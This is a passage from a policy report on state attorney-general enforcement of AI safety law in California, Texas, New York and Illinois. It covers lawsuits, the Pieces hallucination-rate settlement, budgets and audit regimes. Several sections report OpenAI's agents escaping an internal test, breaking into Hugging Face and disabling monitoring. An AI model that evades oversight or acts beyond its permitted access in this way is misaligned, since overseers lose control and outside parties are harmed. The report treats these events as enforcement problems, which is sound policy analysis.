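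Bonta sued about six weeks after the subpoena, hardly enough time to repeat METR's analysis. Much of the reported evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

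OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The allegations are unproven. If the case goes to trial, OpenAI's admissions will help Bonta show what happened, but he will probably need experts to prove that the testing was unreasonably dangerous.

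News reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53 or for breach of the 2025 agreement. SB 53 may fit the facts badly, because it defines a critical incident narrowly and OpenAI's framework reportedly has limited coverage of internal models. The agreement does not specify when the SSC must stop a test. Bonta's choice of claims could therefore reflect the limits of the law as much as any shortage of technical staff.

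The choice affects how much money is at stake. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Any penalty on the Foundation would reduce its charitable funds.

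Suing the Foundation may be more useful as a way to get evidence. Bonta can use discovery to demand the SSC's minutes and question its members under oath. As of December 2026, none of that evidence was public.

Jennings is not known to have announced an investigation or a lawsuit over the break-in. She may be raising it in her office's private meetings with OpenAI, or leaving the case to California. She has not said publicly whether any of the directors she was counting on to report problems told her about the break-in.

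Other AGs have questioned OpenAI. Iowa's Brenna Bird led a group from 15 states that asked for information about the break-in, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Pennsylvania's AG joined a coalition with similar demands, and his office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI never released the research model, and the agents escaped during an internal test. The office may just have used the word loosely, but many of a developer's promises apply only to models it releases.

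Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). His office could enforce the monitoring requirement by checking logs. Experts would have to judge whether a testing environment is secure, and OpenAI thought its own was secure until July.

One of OpenAI's new internal rules would be easier to enforce. When the company's monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If a court made that rule binding, an investigator could compare the time of each alert with the time of the pause. A technologist would still have to check whether OpenAI had set the monitoring system to treat the right events as severe.

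## Texas: the privacy and technology team and its outside law firms

Texas has no role in OpenAI's nonprofit and no law like SB 53. But its attorney general has used a specialist team and private law firms to win two of the largest privacy settlements in the country, $1.4 billion from Meta and $1.375 billion from Google. In 2024 the office also challenged the error rate a company advertised for a medical AI product, which came closer to judging safety than most consumer cases do.

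### The team

Attorney General Ken Paxton launched the team on 4 June 2024 to enforce the state's privacy laws (The Texas Tribune, 2024). He said its targets would include companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly." His office expected the team to become one of the largest of its kind in the country. IAPP's *How Texas strives to be US state privacy enforcement leader* suggests that the expansion may have had more to do with money and an appetite for enforcement than with new legal tools.

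The office's summary of the team's work gives no headcount and doesn't mention technologists. The whole office has more than 4,000 employees, according to FOX 4's *Democrat Nathan Johnson wins Texas Attorney General election* (2026), but they also enforce child support and defend state laws in court.

The Texas Attorney General's Office reported that, in about a year, the team investigated the data practices of more than 200 companies and a new web portal brought in over 2,000 privacy complaints. Some of those investigations probably consisted of only a letter and a reply.

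Many of the cases on the office's list require only checking documents or records. Investigators can look up whether a data broker has registered with the Texas Secretary of State. The state's suit against General Motors alleges that the company sold driving data to car insurers, which contracts and payment records can show. The Pieces Technologies case was harder because the company was advertising a measurement.

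### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Language models sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations, and an invented allergy in a summary could hurt a patient. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold.

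In August 2023 the company had announced a severe rate a hundred times higher, at less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The same press release also gives the rate as "<.001", which is equal to 0.1%, but adding a percent sign to it would make it a hundred times smaller. The software may have improved, since the chief executive said at the time that the rate was falling rapidly and would soon be below 1 in a million. But an investigator who knew nothing about machine learning could still ask for the test results behind the hundredfold drop and check whether the percent sign was added by mistake.

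Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. At that volume, a severe error rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 summaries with a severe error, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 5,400.

In its 2023 announcement, Pieces Technologies credited its low error rate to methods including "adversarial AI" and human supervision, but did not explain how it counted errors. Suppose a second AI system flagged the summaries that might contain a severe error, and a physician reviewed only those.

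This method would save physicians a great deal of time, but they would never see the errors that the second AI missed. If the AI caught only half of the severe errors, the measured rate of severe errors would be at most half the true rate. To estimate how many errors the AI missed, Pieces would have to give physicians a sample of the summaries that the AI had not flagged. An investigator should ask how Pieces counted its errors and, if it relied on a second AI, whether physicians ever checked such a sample.

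Texas settled with Pieces in September 2024, three months after the team's launch. Paxton's office said its investigation found that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. No corrected rate or independent test of the software is on record.

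The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises to follow certain rules without admitting that it broke the law. Pieces has to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and give customers more explicit information about how to use the products and how they could cause harm. The company paid no penalty. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years, but that the attorney general can end it after one year if the company asks.

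Pieces insisted that its rate was accurate and complained that Paxton's press release "misrepresents" the agreement. The public can't tell who was right.

Texas may not have needed to know the true rate. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) reports that, in the state's view, its Deceptive Trade Practices Act lets the attorney general pursue a deceptive claim even if no consumer relied on it. Bracewell and Syed write that this opens any public statement by a technology company to scrutiny for "deviation from a company's practices". If a court accepted the state's reading, the office could win by showing that Pieces had no adequate basis for its number, which would take a record check and some help from a statistician.

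### What a test of the rate would have cost

Independently confirming the advertised rate would have been almost impossible. If reviewers find no severe errors in *n* random summaries, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Researchers at UMass Amherst and the company Mendel found that a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. At that speed, the review would take 460,000 hours, or about 255 years of work for one clinician.

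Disproving the claim would be much cheaper. If the true rate were still 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of containing at least one severe error, compared with 3% if the advertised rate were correct. The review would take about 4,600 hours and cost $2.3 million at $500 an hour, the bottom of the range California expects to pay experts. That is still a lot to spend on a case that ended without a penalty. The UMass and Mendel researchers also tried an automated detector, which tended to report too many hallucinations. An investigator could tolerate this, because a clinician can discard the false alarms.

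The hospitals might have had better evidence than any new test would have produced. Clinicians edit the software's drafts, and Pieces guaranteed its error rate by contract, so a hospital had a reason to track mistakes. The office could have asked hospitals for those edits and any complaints.

If a frontier developer makes a false claim about catastrophic risk, such as that its model cannot help somebody build a biological weapon, there may be no record of smaller errors to examine before the first serious one. As with Pieces, an attorney general can still ask what the company counted as severe, how it chose the sample, who checked the results, and which version of the product it tested. But even a company with good answers may be wrong about the risk.

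### What the AI law lets the office demand

Since 1 January 2026, Texas has also had a law written for AI, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. It bans building or deploying AI systems for certain harmful purposes, including discriminating unlawfully, producing child sexual abuse material, and encouraging suicide, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can sue under it.

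For private companies, most of these bans depend on intent. A developer that carelessly released a model capable of shutting down a hospital's computers probably wouldn't violate the act unless it meant to encourage crime. The act also doesn't require developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents, so Texas has less to check than California does under SB 53.

It does make investigations easy to start. Anyone who lives in Texas can complain through the attorney general's website, and the office may then send the company a civil investigative demand. A single complaint is enough, and the office needn't show reasonable suspicion, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out. The office may ask for:

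- high-level descriptions of the system's purpose, inputs and outputs
- a description of the type of data used to train it
- any metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance
- its known limitations
- a high-level description of monitoring and user safeguards after deployment
- any other relevant documents reasonably necessary for the investigation

A company could answer most of this with a few pages of general prose. The items on metrics and other documents are more useful because they could cover test logs and drafts.

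The office can use this power only after it receives a complaint through its website, and it had until 1 September 2026, eight months after the act took effect, to set up the complaint page under the act's terms. The office can also investigate under its older consumer-protection powers.

If the attorney general concludes that a company has broken the act, he must notify it and wait 60 days before suing. He can't sue if the company fixes the violation within that time, changes its policies, and documents this in writing. Otherwise, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it considers incurable, plus up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. The act presumes that the company used reasonable care, so the state must prove otherwise. A company also has a defense if it discovered the violation through its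 own testing.

A 60-day cure period makes sense for a missing consumer notice but is far too long for a dangerous test. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face four days after the company restarted its cyber evaluations. The act also rules out civil penalties for systems that a company has not deployed, which would probably have protected OpenAI from penalties over its internal research model. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, but only after the 60 days.

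### The budget estimate

While legislators were considering the act, the attorney general's office told them what enforcing it would require. The figures given here come from the Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) and leave out employee benefits and general operating costs.

| Item for the attorney general's office | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries for 12 positions | $1,269,060 |
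| Outside AI experts | $4,000,000 |
| Complaint website, case-management tools and equipment | $4,137,542 |
| Contract staff for IT project management | $250,000 |
| Recurring technology costs | $80,862 |

The 12 positions are four lawyers, two data analysts, two legal assistants, a programmer, a systems administrator, an investigator and a compliance analyst. The data analysts could help with a record check. The programmer and the administrator may have been meant mainly for the complaint system, which needed a lot of software.

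The office planned to get its AI expertise from outside. It wanted $4 million a year for consulting and testifying experts "such as machine learning engineers", 16 times what California's Department of Justice estimated for its SB 53 consultants. At California's hourly rates, this would buy 4,000 to 8,000 hours, or two to four experts working full time. The same amount could instead pay for about eight investigations on the scale of METR's work at OpenAI. That would be enough for a serious safety judgement.

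The same $4 million would pay 29 programmers at the estimate's salary of $137,066. The office may have doubted it could hire good machine learning engineers at that salary, or expected to need them only in some cases.

The estimate was not an appropriation, and the act provided no money. The act also excuses a state agency from any duty under it that the Legislature hasn't specifically funded. An agency that skips a duty for this reason must disclose that in its next budget request and estimate the cost, so the office's request should show whether it has skipped any.

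Texas planned to put some technical specialists outside the attorney general's office. The Department of Information Resources wanted two senior AI technologists, at about $172,000 each, for a program in which companies test AI systems under relaxed rules. It also expected to spend $2 million a year on cloud computing for those tests. The attorney general could ask to borrow the technologists, but the act doesn't require the department to lend them.

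### Private firms in the Meta and Google cases

Texas hired private law firms to work with its own lawyers on its biggest privacy cases. States often pay such firms a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the case recovers. The firm usually advances the cost of experts and gets nothing if it loses. This lets an attorney general's office sue a company with a far larger legal budget without first asking the legislature for money.

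Texas based both cases partly on a state law that restricts the collection of biometric identifiers such as face geometry and voiceprints. It accused Meta of unlawfully capturing the biometric data of millions of Texans. It sued Google in October 2022 for allegedly collecting face geometry and voiceprints without notice and consent, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025). Google's $1.375 billion settlement also covered other claims, including some about location data.

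These cases suit hired experts. A specialist can tell from the code and the stored data whether a company's software measured people's faces, and the company's records show what it told users. The law defines what counts as a violation, so the expert doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The recoveries were also large enough to pay for almost any amount of technical work. A firm that earned a hypothetical 10% of the Meta settlement would receive $140 million, which would cover 35 years of the AI expert budget that Texas estimated in 2025.

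But the cases were slow. In March 2025, almost two and a half years after Texas sued Google over biometrics, the company was still contesting the suit and the court had not set a trial date. Such a delay is acceptable when the state wants compensation for data already collected, but many AI developers would replace a model several times in that period.

### Are litigation experts enough?

Lawyers try medical malpractice cases without going to medical school. Each side hires doctors to testify, and the lawyers look for mistakes in the opposing testimony. An attorney general could hire outside experts for AI cases in the same way. Cases about cyberattacks and biological weapons need different specialists, and an office that employed both would leave one of them idle much of the time. Staff experts could also fall behind in a fast-moving field, while a consultant who still does research has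 to keep up.

Hired experts can also earn much more than a state salary, so the state has more people to choose from. With a contingency fee, the state doesn't have to guess how much expertise it will need before it knows what the case is about. Texas recovered almost $2.8 billion from two companies that employ some of the world's best engineers, so a shortage of its own engineers didn't prevent it from winning.

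This is convincing for lawsuits over past harm to many people, but much less so for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release.

If a tester at an AI company tells an attorney general that the company will launch a dangerous model in three weeks, the office has to decide whether the warning is credible, which records to demand, and whether to ask a court for an emergency order. It may not have time to find a law firm, negotiate a contract and wait for the firm to find an expert without ties to the company. If the office's own lawyers misunderstand the warning, they may not look for outside help at all.

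The other difficulty is that a firm may not recover its costs even if it wins. A firm that won SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation and kept a third would receive about $333,000, less than the roughly $500,000 it might spend on a technical investigation like METR's. A Texas case under the AI act would be even less attractive, since the penalty for one violation is at most $200,000 unless the violation continues. An order that stops a risky test or requires better monitoring produces no money for a firm to share, however much harm it prevents.

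Contingency fees could still work for some claims against frontier developers. If a company made a false safety claim to millions of paying customers, the penalties and refunds might be large enough for a firm to take the case. But the firm would have a financial reason to prefer a large payment to stricter testing. The attorney general would have to control the settlement talks and be willing to accept less money in exchange for better safeguards.

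A state can solve part of the problem by paying experts by the hour and signing the contracts in advance. Texas's $4 million estimate covered investigations as well as trials, so that amount could have paid for such contracts. A lawyer could then send a system card to an engineer the day a company published it, though someone on staff would still have to know when to do so.

### The new attorney general

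Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator and corporate litigator, will soon decide how much the office relies on outsiders. He beat the Republican Mayes Middleton in November 2026. KERA News' *Democrat Nathan Johnson triumphs in Texas AG race to replace Ken Paxton* (2026) reports an early count of 52.3% to 46%. Paxton gave up the office to run for the US Senate and lost that race.

Johnson has promised to focus on the office's traditional duties, including consumer protection, anti-corruption work and child support, according to Texas Public Radio's *In major upset, Nathan Johnson takes Texas attorney general’s office for Democrats* (2026). Paul Nolette, a political scientist who studies attorneys general, expects Texas to play a smaller part in national litigation under Johnson. That could free lawyers for consumer cases, although Johnson also intends to sue the Trump administration when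 he thinks it has overstepped in Texas.

He will know the AI act already. All 31 members of the Texas Senate, Johnson among them, voted for it in May 2025.

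## New York and Illinois: technical review by another agency or by auditors

New York and Illinois want people with technical skills to review a developer's safety work every year, whether or not the attorney general suspects anything, while Texas planned to hire experts as its cases required them. From January 2027 a new office in New York will collect safety reports from frontier developers, and a university center will help review their frameworks. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors. California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but it doesn't require developers to use one.

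These arrangements could save an AG months of checking records. They are much less likely to settle whether a developer assessed a model's risk correctly, because none of the three states requires anyone to decide that.

### New York's AI unit

On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead enforcement of New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team that works only on AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

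The unit belongs to the Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the office was still building the team in mid-November. The unit's head, Cristy Phillips, was previously the division's special counsel, and Legal 500 says the office was looking for attorneys to staff the unit. Many of the people who are supposed to supply technical expertise to everyone else will therefore be lawyers. James may hire technologists later, or the unit may rely on the bureau for them.

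Besides its work on frontier models, the unit will pursue scams, data breaches, AI-generated intimate images and chatbots that mishandle suicidal users. Victims of those problems complain, but a false claim about catastrophic risk may prompt no complaints until it is too late.

In September, James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. But *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Workers who come forward would have to look to other laws for protection against retaliation.

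For some incidents, James could avoid the safety question. Her office can sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). If a developer's agents broke into a New York company, she could argue that the intrusion itself was illegal, without proving what a careful test would have looked like. The developer would probably reply that it never intended the intrusion.

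### The office in the Department of Financial Services

New York finished amending the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act now uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties the AG can seek by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

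Routine supervision falls to the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* lists what the office will receive:

- reports of critical safety incidents, within 72 hours
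- an assessment of catastrophic risks every quarter
- a disclosure statement at least every other year
- reports from members of the public who suspect an incident

DIGIT must also publish an annual report on the incidents and on the safety of frontier models.

The department can also write rules, including standards for model safety and transparency, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. California's AG has no such power under SB 53. If DIGIT required developers to name their tests and passing scores, investigators would have something definite to check. Developers would very likely object that such a rule goes beyond a transparency law.

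New York budgeted $10.4 million for the RAISE Act, to cover computer systems and a supervisory team, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. California's Department of Justice and emergency office together asked for about $2.8 million for SB 53. At the average cost of California's SB 53 positions, $10.4 million would pay for about 42 people, though some of the money will go to the computer systems. Large developers also pay fees towards the oversight, so DIGIT should be less exposed to a state deficit than the California positions.

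DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, is also a lawyer. He was general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security and compliance company, before Governor Kathy Hochul appointed him in September. WRFA reports that cybersecurity and AI experts elsewhere in the department were already working on the act and that DIGIT would hire more people in the following months. Hochul's administration had not said how many.

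Most of the scientists will come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. The center, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from a $500 million state partnership called Empire AI. Even if most of them keep their university jobs, this is more technical help than California or Texas has planned for its AG.

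The center's main weakness is its limited access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists could run a public model hundreds of times and find that it does something its developer says it can't, but they would need the developer's agreement to examine a version without safeguards or an internal model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

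### From a suspicion to a lawsuit

Suppose a developer writes in its system card, "Our tests found no serious cyber risk", but calls the risk "moderate" in the quarterly assessment it files with DIGIT. A DIGIT analyst who reads both would notice the difference and could ask the Binghamton scientists whether both statements can be true.

DIGIT could not take the case much further. It can fine developers for certain breaches of the disclosure and fee rules, but the AG sues over false statements about catastrophic risk, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT would have to send the assessment to James. The act allows DIGIT to share these documents with other authorities but, going by the "may" in WRFA's summary, does not require it to.

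James's lawyers would then check records to find out why the two documents differ, and she could bring a deception case if a manager had toned down the public one. DIGIT would have supplied the tip, without which her lawyers might never have seen the quarterly assessment.

The case is harder if both documents say "no serious cyber risk" and the company believed it, but its tests were too easy. Comparing the documents wouldn't reveal the problem. The Binghamton scientists might find it by attacking test networks with the public version of the model. That would be a real safety judgement by people James doesn't employ, but she would need one of them to testify to use it in court. The company's lawyers would question how the center had chosen its tests and who its donors were.

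A whistleblower might also go to James first, and she would then want DIGIT's files. The department answers to the governor, but voters elect the AG separately, so a governor who disliked a case could have the department delay handing them over. James could still demand the same documents from the company.

A more likely failure is that each office leaves it to the other to ask whether a company's tests were any good. The RAISE Act doesn't make developers wait for DIGIT's approval before releasing a model. A company could file every document on time, DIGIT could find them complete, and James could see no reason to investigate, without anyone in state government having evaluated the tests.

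### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the AG can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Developers must report critical safety incidents to both the state's emergency agency and the AG within 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In California and New York, another agency receives these reports and decides whether to pass them to the AG.

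The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine says the act also sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence and for screening out conflicts of interest.

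The auditors determine whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols", according to the law firm Akerman. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company that faithfully followed a weak framework. Akerman compares the act to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information but leaves investors to decide whether the shares are worth buying.

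Developers must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what they publish, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
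- the developer's internal controls
- the people who worked on the audit and how the auditor handled their conflicts of interest
- the methods used

The lead auditor must also sign a certification. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may black out trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

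Lawyers disagree about what the AG gets. McDermott and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* say that the developer must send the AG a redacted copy, while Crowell & Moring say the AG receives a copy on request. If the AG's copy is redacted, it could omit the results of cyber and biological weapons tests, which an investigator would most want to see. But the developer must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so the AG could probably obtain it during an investigation.

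### What the Illinois attorney general could do with an audit

A report that lists a material deviation would give the AG a strong start on a case. Someone with full access would already have read the company's records, identified the broken promise and asked for an explanation. The AG's lawyers could then ask for the documents behind that finding instead of searching all the records.

An audit under the Illinois act would have helped with the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment, and nobody outside the company knew whether it had written a report justifying that decision. An auditor would have had good reason to ask for the report and note if it was missing. The auditor would also have had to choose between two readings of OpenAI's framework. Lawyers in the AG's office are better placed to make that choice, so they shouldn't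 treat an auditor's finding of compliance as conclusive.

Yearly audits are also slow. An auditor might not report on a model released in February until the following year, when the developer may have replaced it. An auditor working before the Hugging Face break-in could have discovered that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring system on its cyber tests, but only if the auditor had happened to look at those tests.

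An auditor could also find that a developer "substantially complied" despite a serious failure. If a developer made 400 safety decisions in a year and broke its framework in two of them, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of missing both. Even an auditor who found them might reasonably conclude that the developer had substantially complied, because the other 398 decisions followed the framework, even if one of the two was the decision to release a dangerous model.

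A favorable audit could also make enforcement harder. If the AG later sued, the developer would show the judge a signed report from an independent expert. The AG would need an expert of at least equal standing to explain what the auditor had missed.

### California's verifiers and registry

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The laws govern who may carry out an audit if a company wants one. Neither requires a developer to have one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

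SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", which must first show that they know how to assess AI risks. Developers have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of AI controls that state law requires must be on a public registry. Applicants describe their services and procedures and list any certifications, so registration doesn't prove much about an auditor's skill. The independence rules are stricter. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

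State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed nine days after the two laws, gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to open the registry. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to keep those dates.

The AG has only a small role in this system. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the AG. The final version of SB 813 leaves the choice of verifiers to the agency.

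CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a very different early version of the bill, under which the AG would have chosen private organizations to certify AI models, approved the organizations' plans for handling dangers such as biological weapons, and written rules on their conflicts of interest. If a certified model later hurt somebody, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The AG could have charged fees to cover the costs, but an office with little technical staff would still have had to decide which organizations were competent to certify the most dangerous models. A bad choice would have protected careless developers in court.

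A later version of SB 813 would have given the AG a seat on a commission to set standards for AI audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped the commission. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, had also proposed the AI expertise program for the AG's department that legislators shelved in 2025. Legislators have now placed some of that expertise in a different agency.

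| Law | Who does the technical work | Is it compulsory? | The AG's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT, with scientists at Binghamton | Developers must file reports, but need no approval for a model | Sues over false statements and missing reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Yes, every year from 2028 | Receives incident reports and audits, and sues |
| California SB 813 | Verifiers the Government Operations Agency designates | No | No part in choosing verifiers |
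| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a state registry | Registration only, from 2029 | Can act against auditors the agency refers |

### Who picks the auditor

An auditor that a developer chooses has a reason to keep the developer happy. The Illinois ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in OpenAI, but it can't sensibly cover the audit fee. Only a few companies will need these audits, so losing one client could cost a specialist firm a large part of its income.

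Auditors can also feel pressure to keep their access to companies. METR worried about losing access even though it took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI. An Illinois developer has to let some auditor in every year, which should reduce this worry, but the developer can still choose a different auditor the next time.

The state could remove much of the pressure by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee on developers. New York already charges developers for its oversight. Alternatively, Illinois could let developers choose an auditor but require them to give the AG a reason for replacing it within, say, four years. The AG could judge that reason without technical staff.

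### Which standards the auditors use

The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from accounting, where it means the established rules for checking financial statements. The auditor of a frontier developer has far fewer established rules to follow. California's registry refers to standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their best-known AI standards mostly cover how a company organizes its work, for example whether it assigns responsibility for risks and keeps records. They don't specify how many attempts a cyber test needs or how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous.

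This matters less for the Illinois audits than one might expect. If a framework promises a cyber test before every release, the auditor can compare the release dates with the test logs. But if it promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, the auditor has to either decide what is sufficient or just confirm that someone at the company said the safeguards were sufficient. The second option is cheaper and less likely to upset the client.

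SB 813 requires California's agency to convene working groups to identify suitable standards and report to the Legislature. This may be its most useful provision for other states, since Illinois auditors could adopt the standards the groups identify. The executive order also called for advice, by 16 November, on having outside organizations verify the documents that frontier developers already file. Under that proposal, the state would depend on the verification organizations both to decide which standards are adequate and to judge whether developers meet them.

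### Telling a good audit from a poor one

An AG's lawyers could catch a very bad audit by reading the report. They could see whether it names the model versions, whether the team included anyone with experience testing AI systems, how many decisions the auditors examined, and whether they relied entirely on interviews with managers.

Audits that look competent are harder to assess. METR noticed that the first set of transcripts it got from OpenAI was incomplete. An auditor who missed this could have written a clear, careful report on that set, and a lawyer reading it would have had no reason to suspect that transcripts were missing.

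The AG therefore still needs a technologist, though perhaps only for a small part of each audit. The office could pick five findings from a report, demand the records behind them and pay an expert for 100 hours to repeat the auditor's work. At the rates California expects to pay, this would cost between $50,000 and $100,000. Auditors who knew the state might repeat any part of their work would have good reason to do it properly, although checking five findings wouldn't prove that the rest of the audit was sound.

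It can also cost more to supervise auditors than to enforce the law they audit against. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, more than twice what California's Department of Justice requested for SB 53.

### The case for relying on auditors

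Supporters answer that an imperfect auditor is better than none. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. This argument is persuasive for the record check, because a manager who wanted to skip a promised test would have to hide the omission from an outside auditor who can see the files and has to sign the result.

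Clients also pay the accountants who audit public companies, and investors still find those audits useful. But federal regulators inspect the accounting firms, and judges and investors have had generations to learn what a good financial audit looks like. The agency running California's registry might develop similar experience in time, but it still has to write its first set of criteria.

Passing weak laws first may also be the quickest way to get strong ones. California's Legislature had cut mandatory audits from SB 53 only a year earlier. A registry and a few years of Illinois audits would make a later requirement easier to adopt. MLex (2026) describes the California laws as a first step toward the infrastructure for future audit requirements.

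OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both California bills, according to *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. The companies may really want outside checks, but they would also find it easy to support voluntary audits that might help them in court.

A Massachusetts Senate bill would go further, according to the same article, by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed the bill, and OpenAI backed a narrower version. California's executive order called for advice on placing verifiers inside developers' labs to conduct periodic evaluations.

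Evaluators with that kind of access could make much of the safety judgement for the AG while a model was still in use, but the state would have to decide how much risk is too much. If an evaluator reported that a model had broken into 12 of 40 test networks, the AG could use that number to show that a developer had lied about its results. To show that the developer should have withheld the model, the AG would need a limit in the company's framework or in state law, or an expert who could persuade a judge that 12 was too many.

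## Smaller offices: hiring technologists and sharing staff

Several smaller offices have begun to hire technologists, usually one each and mainly for privacy cases, though the same people could help check an outside auditor's work. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States’ Tech Hiring Push* (2025) counted at least six states bringing in technical experts: California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware. None of the smaller offices is known to have hired a technologist to work only on AI.

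### Who the offices have hired

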